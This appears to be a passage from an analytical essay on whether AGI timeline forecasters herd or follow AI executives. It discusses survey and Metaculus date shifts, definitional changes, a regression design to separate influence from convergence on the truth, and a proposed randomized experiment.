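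Nobody can calculate that ratio for AGI until it arrives, but herding should at least make forecasts more similar, and the large groups show no sign of converging. In October 2022, superforecasters' date for a version of Metaculus' general AI question was 20 years later than the Metaculus community's. In 2026, superforecasters' estimated AGI date was about 24 years later than the community's date for general AI, though the questions differ, so the increase may not be real. People who copy a conclusion often copy its reasoning too, but the Forecasting Research Institute found in LEAP's fourth wave that panelists who agreed on a direction gave very different reasons for it.

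Copying is more likely among the few people who build timeline models. Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose dates converged during 2026, are co-authors, so they presumably influenced each other, though they were also reading the same METR report.

Some copying can improve forecasts. *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* models people who each choose between looking for information and following others. Following spreads what a few people have learned, but the crowd can settle on the wrong answer if too few investigate. The quality of AGI forecasts may therefore depend more on how many people do original work than on how many publish a date.

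### New respondents and new definitions

Changing a survey's respondents or wording should shift its forecast date at that point, regardless of what is happening in AI. The researcher surveys mostly reflect a real shift in opinion, because neither AI Impacts' wording nor its new venues account for the fall in the HLMI date. The LEAP panelists who answered twice also changed their minds, but about AI's importance rather than when AGI will arrive.

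Turnover among Metaculus users could explain some of the swings since 2023, because a few dozen active users have so much weight. It is unlikely to explain a fall of 26 years in about a year, especially since the weak question fell sharply at the same time and Samotsvety's members also moved their dates earlier.

Executives and modellers changed their definitions more than other forecasters did. The AI Futures Project added its no-slowdown condition in August 2026, and Altman and Amodei replaced their milestones. These changes make some gaps impossible to calculate, but they did not create the two large gaps calculated earlier, since the definition of HLMI stayed the same and Metaculus loosened its criteria only slightly.

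### Why the order of moves cannot settle it

Suppose a company finishes training a much better model in January and releases it in July. In January, its chief executive moves his AGI date two years earlier. Metaculus users move theirs in July, and a survey of researchers records the change in December. The executive moved first only because he saw the model first, and the other forecasters might have changed their dates in the same way if he had said nothing.

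Forecasters can also influence others without revising their own dates, so influence may not appear as one revision following another. Hassabis has stayed near 2030 while other people's dates moved toward his. They may have reached that view on their own, or they may gradually have given him more credit as AI improved. In both cases, all of the narrowing in the decomposition would come from independents.

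Researchers can separate the two causes once they know the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested whether the biases of language models had spread to Metaculus forecasts. Shifts in the community's forecasts had a correlation of 0.20 with the direction of the models' predictions, but the correlation disappeared after the analysis accounted for people and models both moving toward the truth.

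A similar test for executives would fit an equation such as

shift in forecast = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + c × (executive's forecast − old forecast)

Here b measures how far forecasters moved toward the actual outcome, and c measures any additional pull toward the executive's prediction. Nobody can estimate b and c for AGI dates because there is no outcome yet. Researchers could estimate them for resolved questions on benchmark scores or company revenue where an executive had made a prediction.

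The lack of influence from language models does not show that executives lack influence too. Metaculus users were more accurate than the best language model on the study's questions, with an average Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161, so they had little to gain by deferring to it. They could have more to gain by deferring to executives, who have seen systems that the users have not.

An experiment would show more clearly whether forecasters follow AI executives. LEAP could show a random half of its panel an executive's latest statement before asking everyone for an AGI date. Both halves would have seen the same AI progress, so any consistent difference between their dates would come from the statement.
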